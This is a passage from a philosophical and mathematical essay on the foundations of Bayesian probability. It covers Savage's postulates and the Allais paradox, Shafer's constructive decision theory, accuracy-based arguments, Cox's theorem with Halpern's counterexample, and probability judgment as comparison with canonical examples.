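Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because gamble 1 makes them rich for certain and gamble 2 might leave them with nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3. They will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a drop in their chance of winning from 11% to 10% for a prize five times as large.

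No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) for the utilities of nothing, half a million and two and a half million. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

u(0.5) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5),

and taking 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(2.5). Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 gives exactly the opposite inequality once 0.89 u(0) has been taken from both sides. The table shows which postulate is at fault. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do gambles 3 and 4. If we cover up that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4. The sure-thing principle requires the same choice in both pairs, and people who choose gambles 1 and 4 break it.

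Savage broke it too when he first considered the choices. He preferred gambles 1 and 4, and he admitted that he still felt the attraction. Then he drew up the tickets in a table like this one and reasoned that if one of the last 89 came up, his choice would make no difference. So he only had to decide what he wanted if one of the first eleven came up, and in that case he preferred half a million for certain to a ten-in-eleven chance of two and a half million. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error.

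Savage's initial preferences were not obviously an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend his revision of them as genuine reasoning, by which a person can make his own preferences consistent. But they deny that it entitles behavioural scientists to identify and correct errors in other people's choices. Someone else might study the same table and still choose gambles 1 and 4. She might say that winning nothing in gamble 2 would be worse than winning nothing in gamble 4, because she would have given up a certain fortune.

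A Bayesian can accommodate her choices by listing "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a separate consequence, so that they break no postulate. But almost any choices can be made to fit the postulates this way. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg consider the general strategy of counting every impulse and temptation as part of a person's utilities. They object that utility then becomes whatever is left of the person's preferences once belief is factored out, which would make it trivial to say that she ought to maximise it.

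### Preferences that have yet to be made

According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the British statistician Dennis Lindley held that people who refuse to be Bayesians should say which axioms they reject. Allais could answer that he rejected the sure-thing principle. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer objected to how all the postulates are supposed to work.

Savage's postulates test whether a person's preferences are consistent. When Savage found that he had chosen gambles 1 and 4, he concluded from the postulates that something was wrong, as he might have if he had found that two of his beliefs contradicted each other. Such a test presupposes that the person has preferences before she starts to deliberate, and the first postulate presupposes that she has them for every pair of acts. Savage's defenders usually treat this as part of the idealisation. They agree that experiments have found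 people violating the postulates, but they consider the experiments irrelevant because a norm can be valid even when people violate it.

Shafer replied that Savage's argument can't be insulated from the experiments in this way, since they refute assumptions it relies on. If people had definite but inconsistent preferences, we could call them irrational and keep the norm. But when patients and physicians choose differently depending on whether they read about survivors or deaths, it is hard to say which treatment they really preferred. Meacham and Weisberg give a more everyday example. Many people will cross town to pay $40 for groceries that cost $50 nearby, but won't make the same trip to pay $2,285 for a computer that costs $2,295. The trip saves $10 in both cases, so if asked how much the drive was worth to them, these people would give an answer that depended on what they were shopping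 for.

On Shafer's account, a person facing an unfamiliar decision therefore has to construct her preferences. One way is to list the possible states and consequences, assign probabilities to the states and utilities to the consequences, and do Savage's calculation. Shafer described this as an argument by analogy between her problem and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, who has a complete list of what may happen, knows the chances, and knows what each prize is worth to him. The more her problem resembles the gambler's, the more cogent the argument is. The resemblance is close for an insurer with long records of house fires, but much weaker for a student deciding whether to become a doctor. Shafer held that a different kind of argument is sometimes more cogent.

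In the Allais choices, Savage's table is a good argument for treating the two pairs alike, and it persuaded him. Someone who wants to be sure of a fortune has an argument for treating them differently, which he may find equally good. On the constructive view, neither person is reporting a preference he already had. The postulates don't decide between them, because the issue is whether the person choosing should adopt one of those postulates, the sure-thing principle, as a guide here.

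Some support for Shafer comes from writers who want to repair Savage's system. Gaifman and Liu point out that John, in the kitchen, forms a preference by considering how likely the egg is to be good and how much he dislikes washing saucers, not by questioning himself about his preferences. The representation theorem goes the other way, deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences. Gaifman and Liu still consider this useful, because if the postulates about preference can be justified directly as requirements of rationality, the justification extends to probability and utility. But John needs to know how likely the egg is to be good, and he can't work that out from the postulates.

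In the discussion published with Shafer's article in *Statistical Science*, John Pratt charged that departures from expected utility are incoherent. Shafer thought Pratt's comments egregiously unfair. Tversky privately agreed with him that such rhetoric was excessive, but admitted that when he talked with Howard Raiffa he agreed with Raiffa too. Tversky advised Shafer not to let the criticism upset him, since he had attacked an established tradition with passionate followers.

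Pratt's answer doesn't meet the objection. If the person's preferences are not yet formed, they cannot be incoherent, and the question is why she should form them to satisfy the postulates. A Bayesian can give a better answer. Raiffa and another decision analyst, Ralph Keeney, had long emphasised that successful Bayesian decision analysis is constructive, and someone who takes this view can still recommend the postulates as rules for forming preferences. Transitivity is a strong candidate for such a rule, but the requirement to rank every pair of acts is a much weaker one, since most of the pairs will never be on offer and ranking them takes work. Savage's proof nevertheless requires both. A person who ranks only the acts she has reason to compare may satisfy every other postulate as far as her preferences go and still have no unique probability for anything.

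### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, since the person considers every state and every act in advance, then chooses once. Taken to its extreme, this would mean planning the rest of one's life in every detail, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He thought that even a picnic could not be planned this way. In practice a person has to work in a small world, a simplified description with a manageable list of states and consequences.

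The consequences in a small world are never really final. In another of Savage's examples, which Gaifman and Liu also take up, someone must choose between buying a bathing suit and buying a tennis racket. Owning the bathing suit is a consequence with a fixed value in the small world, but in a more detailed description it is more like a lottery ticket, because its value depends on where the buyer's friends decide to go.

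This can distort her probabilities. Suppose she thinks they are as likely as not to go to the beach, and a bathing suit is worth 9 units of utility to her at the beach and 1 unit anywhere else. One ticket gives her a bathing suit if they go to the beach, and another gives her one if they don't. The beach ticket is worth 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 to her and the other is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, while a bathing suit for certain is worth 5. An analyst who treats the bathing suit as a prize of fixed value will conclude that her probability for the beach is 0.9, because the beach ticket is worth nine-tenths as much to her as the prize, even though her probability is 0.5 in the more detailed description.

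The error could change a decision. Suppose a parking permit costs 7 units and is worth 10 at the beach and nothing elsewhere. She should buy it at a probability of 0.9, when its expected value is 9, but not at 0.5, when its expected value is 5.

Savage's postulates may not expose the mistake. They would if tennis rackets were among the prizes, because a racket is worth more away from the beach. She would then prefer the beach ticket when the prize was a bathing suit and the other ticket when it was a racket, which violates the postulate on comparing probabilities. But if the prizes are all bathing suits of varying quality, and each is nine times as useful at the beach as elsewhere, her preferences in the small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield a probability of 0.9. Savage discovered this possibility himself. He thought it was unlikely to mislead people, but admitted that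 he couldn't give a practical test for telling when it had.

The natural Bayesian response is to add detail until further detail makes no difference. A person deciding how much she values a bathing suit can list the beach and the tennis courts as separate circumstances in which she might own it. But its value at the beach depends on the weather, whether the others want to swim and how cold the water is, and these depend on other things in turn. Savage supposed that behind the small worlds there is a fully described "grand world" in which the person's preferences are definite, and that a small world is accurate if it agrees with the grand one. Shafer denied that people have any such preferences. On his view people construct their small worlds too, and a critic of an expected-utility analysis may question its choice of states and consequences.

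Binmore thinks that Savage was right about small worlds but that his followers forgot the restriction. In a small world, as Binmore reads Savage, Alice imagines each body of evidence she might receive and asks what probabilities she would then assign by gut feeling. These will usually be inconsistent, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to the judgments she trusts more, until they all follow from a single initial distribution. She reaches that distribution at the end of her thinking, whereas modern Bayesians start from it. The demand for consistency makes sense here because it helps her find out what she thinks. But in a large world, such as science or macroeconomics, she can't consider every possible surprise beforehand, and Binmore compares insisting on Savage's axioms there to using flat geometry on a round earth.

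This may make Savage more cautious than he was. He harshly criticized the attempt to plan a whole life at once, but he still considered the "look before you leap" principle the proper subject of his theory, and he hoped that people could isolate small problems and treat them by the same rules. The restriction is sensible whether or not it was Savage's. It leaves Binmore close to Shafer in practice, since both would use Bayesian methods where the problem is enough like a game and refuse to call them the only rational methods elsewhere.

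Gaifman and Liu try to repair Savage's framework. They object to its constant acts, which oblige John to put a value on getting a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. He may be able to imagine this miracle, but Savage's theory requires him to weigh it as seriously as real possibilities. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the person isn't indifferent between them and we want utilities only for acts with finitely many consequences. They also remove a technical assumption that forced Savage to work with uncountably many states. Their theory is more realistic and answers the complaint about miracles, but it doesn't answer Shafer's objection, because the person must still rank every act in an infinite collection.

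Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that real problems do not come with lists of states and outcomes. In their theory, a person chooses between descriptions of actions written in a simple programming language. They show that if her preferences among these descriptions satisfy suitable axioms, an analyst can construct states and outcomes under which she maximises expected utility. The theory allows her choices to depend on wording, since two descriptions of the same action may count as different programs.

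Shafer had already used the title "Constructive Decision Theory" for a very different proposal. He finished it as a working paper in December 1982 but didn't publish it until 2016. *Savage Revisited* grew out of its appendix on small worlds. He argued that value, like belief, is limited in detail. A person adopts goals, such as finding a job near her family, but these don't determine a value for every variation in how her life might go. She can score her possible actions by the goals they would serve, combining those goals with degrees of belief that are no more detailed than her evidence. She doesn't need to extend her goals or beliefs to a grand world, or, in Shafer's phrase, to worry about "the price of beans in China".

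### Being a Bayesian and looking like one

Someone who did satisfy all the postulates could be represented as having additive degrees of belief and maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this doesn't mean she has those beliefs or makes her decisions in that way. A cash machine isn't a human bank teller who never tires, even though it can be represented as one.

A Bayesian who wants to draw a conclusion about belief from the theorem must add a premise: when such a representation exists, it describes what the person really believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg think this premise fails however it is understood. If it is a claim about psychology, it has little evidence behind it, because people with the required preferences are not available for study and someone could come to have those preferences in many ways. The Bayesian may instead define "degree of belief"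 as whatever number the theorem delivers. Then everyone who has degrees of belief has additive ones by definition, and it is pointless to tell people that their degrees of belief ought to be additive.

David Christensen, who had tried to free the betting argument from its dependence on preferences, proposed replacing the premise with the norm that someone more confident of B than of A should prefer a prize if B is true to the same prize if A is true. He argued that only additive degrees of belief would then match the preferences of someone who satisfied the postulates. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any numbers that rank the propositions in the same order will match those preferences equally well. Suppose the spectator's choices fit probabilities of 0.8 that Curt will win and 0.2 that he won't, but all her degrees of belief are the squares of the probabilities that fit her choices. She then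 believes to degree 0.64 that he will win and to degree 0.04 that he won't, which sum to 0.68. She still prefers tickets on whatever she is more confident of, as Christensen's norm requires. If she takes the square roots of her degrees of belief before calculating what to do, she will also always make the same choices as the Bayesian.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argues that the two sets of numbers are different notations for the same state of mind. On this view, only the order of her degrees of belief is real, and there is no fact about whether she is much more confident of one thing than of another or only slightly more. A Bayesian who accepts this keeps additivity only as a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

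The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers a better reply. If a person's choices fit the expected-utility pattern throughout, the best explanation is that she has roughly the beliefs and desires the pattern suggests. It would be odd for a mind to take squares and then square roots. This is a reasonable way to interpret such a person, but it supports a conclusion about what she probably believes, and the Bayesian needed one about what everyone ought to believe. For that purpose, as Meacham and Weisberg observe, the theorem does not help in choosing between additive probabilities and non-additive measures such as Shafer's. The choice depends on whether each can be paired with a decision rule that respects the postulates, and on whether there was good reason to accept the postulates.

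## The arguments from accuracy and from consistent reasoning

The arguments from betting and from preference both use choices to draw conclusions about belief. Two others don't rely on choice, so they should apply even to the people Christensen imagined, who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. The first is that non-additive degrees of belief are further from the truth than they need to be. The second is that any way of reasoning with numbers that respects ordinary logic is probability, perhaps on a different scale. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, summarised the many demonstrations that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability, and concluded that statistical inference rests on probability alone.

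### Scoring beliefs against the truth

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure of the accuracy of forecasts such as "the chance of rain is 30%". Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. For each proposition, take the difference between this value and the forecaster's degree of belief, and square it. The Brier score is the sum of the squares, so a lower score is better. (Some writers use the average instead, which changes none of the comparisons below.)

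Suppose someone believes A to degree 0.6 and also believes not-A to degree 0.6. If A is true, her score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and her score is still 0.52. If she believed each to degree 0.5, she would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So she can tell that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth than her own numbers without learning anything about A. One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores better whatever the facts are.

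De Finetti proved that this example is typical. For any set of degrees of belief that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them has a better Brier score in every case, and no set that obeys them can be beaten in this way. We can see why by plotting the degree of belief in A on the horizontal axis and the degree of belief in not-A on the vertical axis. The perfect beliefs are at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if it is false, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the perfect point. The pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line between these two points. For any point off the line, the nearest point on it is closer to both ends. Any move from a point on the line increases the distance to at least one end.

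The spectator's 0.8 for Curt's winning and 0.05 for his not winning score 0.0425 if he wins and 1.5425 if he doesn't. The nearest additive pair, 0.875 and 0.125, scores lower in both cases, about 0.031 and 1.531. The pair a Bayesian might have expected her to adopt, 0.8 and 0.2, doesn't dominate hers, because it scores 0.08 if Curt wins.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, describes the game that de Finetti and Savage based on this theorem. They imagined offering a miser a dollar to state her numbers, if she agreed to pay part of it back according to her score. She loses money needlessly if her numbers are non-additive, so the game is close to a Dutch book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that de Finetti's betting argument and his scoring argument lead to the same concept of coherence.

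Lindley tried to extend the result beyond Brier's formula. In "Scoring rules and the inevitability of probability" (1982) he proved that, for a broad class of scoring rules, a person's numbers can avoid being dominated only if a fixed transformation, which depends on the rule, turns them into probabilities. Suppose the rule takes the square root of each number before applying Brier's formula. Then nothing would dominate the squares of a person's probabilities, such as the 0.64 and 0.04 in the discussion of Savage's theorem. Lindley therefore showed that undominated numbers must be additive on some scale, but not necessarily the one on which the person reports them.

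Changing the scale doesn't solve the spectator's problem, however. If she draws a ball from a bag of twenty, one of them marked, she will give 0.05 to drawing the marked ball and 0.95 to drawing another. A transformation that made both this pair and the pair 0.8 and 0.05 additive would have to turn 0.8 and 0.95 into the same probability, because each is paired with 0.05, but she doesn't mean the same thing by them. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, went on to challenge users of belief functions and other methods to do anything that probability could not do better.

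### Joyce's argument

Joyce wanted an argument that did not assume people care only about money. He held that a full belief is either right or wrong, whereas a degree of belief is an estimate of a truth value, and closeness counts for estimates. Nobody should guess that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in his next ten at-bats, but 3.27 may be a very good estimate. He argued that a rational person wants her estimates to be accurate for the sake of having accurate beliefs, whatever she does with them.

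He did not assume that the Brier score was the right measure. He set out six conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet:

- Structure: small changes in belief make only small changes in inaccuracy, which grows without limit as beliefs move away from the truth.
- Extensionality: inaccuracy depends only on the degrees of belief and on which propositions are true.
- Dominance: moving one degree of belief closer to the truth, and leaving the rest alone, reduces inaccuracy.
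- Normality: the standard is the same whatever the facts are.
- Weak Convexity: if two different sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- Symmetry: if two sets are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards one is exactly as inaccurate as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other.

Joyce proved that under every measure meeting these conditions, any set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability is dominated by some set that obeys them.

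The conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Suppose we add up the absolute differences from the truth instead of their squares. Then 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 in either case, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so neither dominates. With three possibilities the result is worse for the Bayesian. If exactly one of three swimmers will win, someone who gives each of them 1/3 is off by 2/3 for the winner and 1/3 for each loser, for a total of 4/3. Someone who gives each of them 0 is off by a total of only 1, whoever wins, so the non-additive beliefs dominate the additive ones by this measure.

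Weak Convexity excludes the plain measure, since 0.55 and 0.55 also score 1 but the condition requires a lower score. Joyce defended the condition by saying it would be absurd if a change in beliefs made them less accurate and a second, equal change in the same direction restored their accuracy. But this only rules out measures on which the halfway beliefs are less accurate than the beliefs at either end, and on the plain measure they are equally accurate. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher found two of the six conditions implausible and showed that the vindication fails without them.

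Bayesians have a better reason for rejecting the plain measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports that most such arguments now assume a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, someone who knows the chance of an event gets the best average score by believing in it to exactly that degree. The plain measure fails this test because, for a six on a fair die, it gives a degree of belief of 1/6 an average penalty of 0.28 and a degree of belief of 0 a penalty of only 0.17. Both sides agree that a known chance of 1/6 calls for a degree of belief of 1/6, so a Bayesian can ask for a strictly proper rule without assuming that all beliefs are additive. Schervish and colleagues give conditions under which such rules can replace Brier's in de Finetti's theorem.

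The scoring rule must also depend on the number a person gives to what turns out false. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, defends a rule whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, and which depends on nothing else. This works well for people whose beliefs are already additive. But someone who gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation gets a penalty of 0.51, while someone who gives 0.5 to each gets 0.69, so anyone can improve their score by believing everything more strongly.

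### Truth and evidence

A constructive theorist can grant all this about scoring rules and still ask why a degree of belief should be close to 1 when a proposition is true and close to 0 when it is false. Shafer's 1976 book gives the example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Most people have no evidence either way, and in the language of belief functions they give 0 to life and 0 to no life. One of these propositions is true, so their Brier score is 1 whatever the facts are, and assigning 0.5 to each would halve this penalty. But the zeros are a correct description of these people's lack of evidence, not an estimate of whether there is life.

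This result depends on how perfect beliefs are defined. Suppose the perfect number is 1 for a proposition that the evidence proves and 0 for one that it doesn't. The perfect beliefs can then be at (1, 0), at (0, 1), or, when the evidence proves neither side, at (0, 0). The undominated pairs now fill the triangle between these three points, which contains every pair with a sum of 1 or less. The spectator's 0.8 and 0.05 lie inside it, but 0.6 and 0.6 still lie outside. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends Lindley's argument to non-classical logics and finds that undominated beliefs may then have to follow a non-classical probability.

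A Bayesian may reply that the spectator wants to know whether Curt will win, and that what her evidence proves matters only as a guide to that. This is reasonable, and if she offers 0.8 and 0.05 as her best estimates of the two truth values, the accuracy argument shows that she has made a mistake. But it doesn't show that she would be wrong to also want a measure of how much evidence she has.

Even someone who aims at the truth may have to respect her evidence. Joyce himself called accuracy one virtue among many, and counted being well justified as another. Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, considers four ways to make precise the goal of matching one's beliefs to one's evidence. One treats the evidence as a side constraint, which limits the beliefs a person may choose from. On that view, beliefs that would score better are no objection to hers if her evidence forbids them. The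 only additive pairs that dominate the spectator's give Curt between about 0.854 and 0.878. To adopt one, she would have to raise her degree of belief that he will win and more than double her degree of belief that he won't, although she has learned nothing new about either. A Bayesian will say that evidence can't require beliefs that are provably less accurate than they could be, but on the constructive view, the higher numbers would misrepresent the evidence.

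Pruss thinks the accuracy arguments carry some weight, but that someone with a good answer to the betting argument also has three plausible replies to them.

Joyce called it "absurd" to suppose that a rational person has an exact degree of belief in every proposition. When a person's opinions are vague, he required only that at least one additive set of degrees of belief be consistent with them. The spectator satisfies this requirement if she means her numbers as minimums, because 0.8 and 0.2 are consistent with them, as are 0.9 and 0.1.

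### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox published the argument from consistent reasoning in 1946. E. T. Jaynes, another physicist, later made it the foundation of his Bayesian approach to statistics. Cox spoke of how plausible a proposition is in the light of some information. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives a careful list of the assumptions, of which the main ones are these:

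1. The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number.
2. Logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible.
3. The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, and falls as the plausibility of A rises.
4. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. It changes smoothly with both, and rises if either of them does.

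None of these refers to adding or multiplying. The last is an assumption about the order in which people think. To judge whether Curt will stay ahead and break the record, the spectator can ask how plausible it is that he stays ahead, and then how plausible the record is if he does.

Write F for the unknown function that combines these two numbers. Take three propositions, and let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y the plausibility of B given C, and z the plausibility of C. She can find the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining B with C first, which gives F(x, F(y, z)), or by combining A with B first, which gives F(F(x, y), z). The results must agree, because the order of grouping makes no logical difference:

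F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Given the conditions on F, every other solution is multiplication on a different scale. So there is some way of rescaling plausibilities, which we can call w, such that

w(A and B) = w(A given B) × w(B).

A certain proposition must have the value 1 on this scale, because adding it to A leaves the plausibility of A unchanged.

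Negation gives the sum rule. Negating a proposition twice must return its original plausibility, and there are two ways to work out the plausibility of "B and not-A", which must agree. These requirements together imply that, for some positive number m,

w(A)ᵐ + w(not-A)ᵐ = 1.

If we write p for w raised to the power m, p(A) and p(not-A) sum to 1, and p still obeys the product rule. Like Lindley, Cox objects only to people whose numbers no rescaling can make additive. He would accept someone's reports of 0.64 for A and 0.04 for not-A, since with m = 1/2 they become 0.8 and 0.2.

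Some derivations of Bayes's rule from "consistency" skip the hard part, which is justifying the product rule. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents Bayes's rule as the only consistent way to assign degrees of belief as evidence changes, but its derivation starts with the product rule. Bayes's rule then follows in two lines, because "A and B" means the same as "B and A". Cox's achievement was to derive the product rule from weaker assumptions.

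### Twelve points

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern exposed a gap in the derivation with an example. The two ways of grouping three propositions must agree only for numbers that occur together as x, y and z. If there are finitely many possibilities, few combinations occur, and F may behave differently for the others. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Halpern takes twelve possibilities in four groups of three and gives each possibility a weight. The degree of belief in a possibility is its share of the weight, except that when the information leaves open all three members of the last group, he moves a very small weight δ from the first of them to the second.

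| Group | Relative weights | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern multiplies the weights in the later groups by enormous factors to keep the groups from interfering with one another.)

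In each row, F must turn the two middle fractions into the last one. We can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two orders. If we start with 5/11 and 11/19, group 2 gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with this gives (3 − δ)/19, by group 4. If we start with 3/5 and 5/11, group 1 gives 3/11, and combining this with 11/19 gives 3/19, by group 3. The answers differ, so the equation for F fails and no rescaling turns these beliefs into probabilities. Yet the beliefs are not illogical, because the three fractions never occur together in a single chain of propositions. Halpern shows that F can be smooth, and that beliefs in a proposition and its negation still sum to 1.

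Halpern first thought that Cox had overlooked the gap. He withdrew this charge in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), because Cox had explicitly assumed that the equation holds for all numbers. Halpern considered that assumption hard to justify, because it covers values that nobody's degrees of belief need take. If F is smooth enough, the assumption already implies that F is multiplication once the numbers are rescaled. The derivation of the sum rule needs a similar assumption about negation.

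Another repair is to require so many propositions that almost every combination of three numbers occurs. The mathematician Jeff Paris used this requirement to prove the theorem rigorously in 1994, but his version applies only when there are infinitely many possibilities. It doesn't cover a roll of two dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. Instead, they assume that the theory must still work if we imagine the same events repeated, which supplies the missing combinations. Halpern suggests adding irrelevant coin tosses, much as Savage did, or using the same F for every subject.

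Van Horn defends such additions by arguing that a logic that worked for only one problem would have little value. He adds that even a single proposition can have infinitely many degrees of plausibility, depending on the information available. For example, if all we know is that a point lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should change continuously with the triangle's shape.

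This is a good answer for someone who wants one system for all reasoning under uncertainty. On the constructive view we don't need one, so accepting the added assumptions means conceding part of what is in dispute. The assumptions also exclude anyone who uses only a few grades of belief, such as "likely" and "very likely". But the counterexample gives little support to belief functions, since Halpern's strange beliefs are additive and differ from ordinary probabilities by no more than δ. Halpern did not think the counterexample was a reason to give up probability.

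### One number or two

Shafer objects to Cox's first assumption, that the plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, and no repair of the mathematics can answer this objection. In his 1976 book he wrote that a person's degree of belief in A does not fully describe her beliefs about A, because it leaves out how far she doubts it. Describing her doubt takes a second number, her degree of belief in not-A. If her degree of belief in life around Sirius is 0, she may have no evidence at all, in which case her degree of belief in its absence is also 0. Or she may have proof that there is no life there, in which case her degree of belief in its absence is 1. Similarly, the spectator's 0.05 goes with 0.8 in the pool and 0.95 with the bag of balls.

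Halpern calls the assumption that belief takes real-number values a strong one, because it makes any two propositions comparable. Van Horn says this assumption and the one about negation are perhaps the most important point of disagreement. He defends real-number values partly on practical grounds, saying that one number is simpler than two and works with the familiar rule of maximising expected utility.

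Van Horn also disputes Shafer's Sirius example. Shafer had pointed out that someone who expresses ignorance by equal probabilities gives life around Sirius a probability of 1/2 if the alternatives are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets. Van Horn replies that the longer list contains the information that life requires planets, so the two probabilities belong to different states of knowledge. This removes the contradiction, but someone who has known all along that life requires planets must still choose between 1/2, 1/3 and some other number without any evidence about Sirius.

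Van Horn (1999) gave a more direct argument in an exchange on a mailing list. He said that evidence for A is evidence against not-A, so someone whose belief in A rises while her belief in not-A stays the same must be allowing that both could be true. Philippe Smets, who worked on belief functions, asked whether he had read about them. Van Horn's argument doesn't work against a measure of support. If the spectator begins with no evidence about the race and then sees Curt swim fast, her support for his winning rises from 0, while her support for his not winning is already 0 and can't fall. She can still be certain that he won't both win and fail to win.

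Recent statements of the theorem tend to pass over the dispute. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, and mentions in a footnote that Cox assumed real numbers. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies Cox to the law. Some legal scholars hold that courts compare the plausibility of rival accounts of a case, and the paper equates this comparison with the ratio of the accounts' probabilities. That follows if a court's judgments satisfy Cox's assumptions, but the judgments of a juror who finds little evidence for or against an account may not satisfy them.

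Two other recent papers change the axioms, and both show how much the results depend on how they treat negation. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) derives the sum rule by treating the total evidence as the evidence for A plus the evidence for not-A. The probabilities of A and not-A are shares of this total, so they sum to 1. But the rule leaves no place for evidence that supports neither A nor not-A, which the missing 0.15 in the spectator's numbers represents.

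*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) aims to derive possibility theory from axioms that don't presuppose additivity. In possibility theory, "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two. However, the paper keeps the assumption that the value of not-A depends only on the value of A. Since "A or not-A" has the value 1, either A or not-A must have the value 1, and the assumption about negation then gives the other the value 0, which leaves no intermediate degrees. A theory that measures belief in this way has to give up the assumption about negation, as Shafer's does.

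## Probability judgment as comparison with standard examples

The arguments from betting, preference, accuracy and consistency concern how a person's numbers must relate to one another. They don't explain how the spectator gets from what she knows about Curt to 0.8, or what she means by that number. Peter Williams, who had worked on one-sided betting, asked in a review of Shafer's first book what a degree of belief is and how someone might determine hers in a particular case. Shafer replied in *Constructive Probability*.

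### What 0.8 means

Suppose someone is about to draw a ball without looking from a bag that she knows holds 100 balls, 80 of them red. She knows the chance of drawing red and has nothing else to go on, so everyone agrees that her degree of belief in red should be 0.8. Bags with other numbers of red balls form a scale from no reason to expect red up to certainty. Shafer calls these cases canonical examples.

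On his account, a Bayesian who judges that P(A) = p means that her evidence supports A about as strongly as if she knew that a chance process determined the truth and yielded A a fraction p of the time. So if the spectator gives Curt a 0.8 probability of winning, she has compared everything she knows, including his fast start and steadiness, with the bag of 80 red balls, and concluded that she has about as much reason to expect a win as she would have to expect a red ball from the bag.

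She is claiming only that her evidence is more like knowing that the bag holds 80 red balls than like knowing that it holds 50 or 95, and other people can dispute that. She isn't claiming that chance will decide the race, or that her evidence is like the bag in every respect. She also isn't reporting a number that existed in the pool or in her head before she started thinking.

The comparison also links the spectator's judgment to betting, though loosely. In the game with the bag, someone who bets on red at a rate of 0.8 will break even in the long run. Shafer points out that the long run for her judgment can't be a thousand repetitions of Curt's race. Her next problem will come with different evidence, which she must compare with a different bag. At most, her judgments resemble a policy of betting at the known chances in a long series of different games.

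### Three ways to make the comparison

Shafer and Tversky describe three ways to make the likeness between a swimming race and a bag of balls easier to see. The spectator can think about frequencies, and ask how often a swimmer who led by 12 yards with 650 to go has gone on to win. She can think about causes, and ask how strongly the condition of the two swimmers tends to produce each result. Or she can think about bets, and ask at what odds a bet on Curt would feel most like a fair bet on the balls.

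Frequencies work well if she can remember plenty of similar races. Causal stories come to mind more easily, but a vivid story can hide doubts about whether it is true. For example, someone planning a complicated project may predict its length better by looking at how long similar projects took than by thinking through everything that could delay this one. She can ask herself the question about bets whatever her evidence, but for the same reason the question doesn't direct her attention to any of it.

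Frequency, causal propensity and betting are better known as rival theories of what probability is. Shafer and Tversky treat them only as aids to judgment, and a person may use whichever helps. Shafer explains the rivalry historically in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). In the eighteenth century, long-run frequency and rational belief were two aspects of one idea, as they still are in a game of dice. In the middle of the nineteenth century, empiricists wanted to define every scientific term by something observable, so they rejected rational belief as metaphysical and kept frequency. De Finetti and Savage were equally empiricist but chose personal betting rates instead. Outside games of chance, almost nothing is both a frequency and a belief, so each camp thought it had to choose.

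Shafer thinks we don't have to choose between frequency and belief. Probability theory describes one special situation, the game of chance, in which the two coincide. People apply the theory elsewhere by using the game in different ways. A statistician may use it as a benchmark, checking whether a prediction formula does better than chance. A survey researcher creates a small game of chance by picking respondents at random. The spectator draws an analogy to the game.

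### Probability theories as languages

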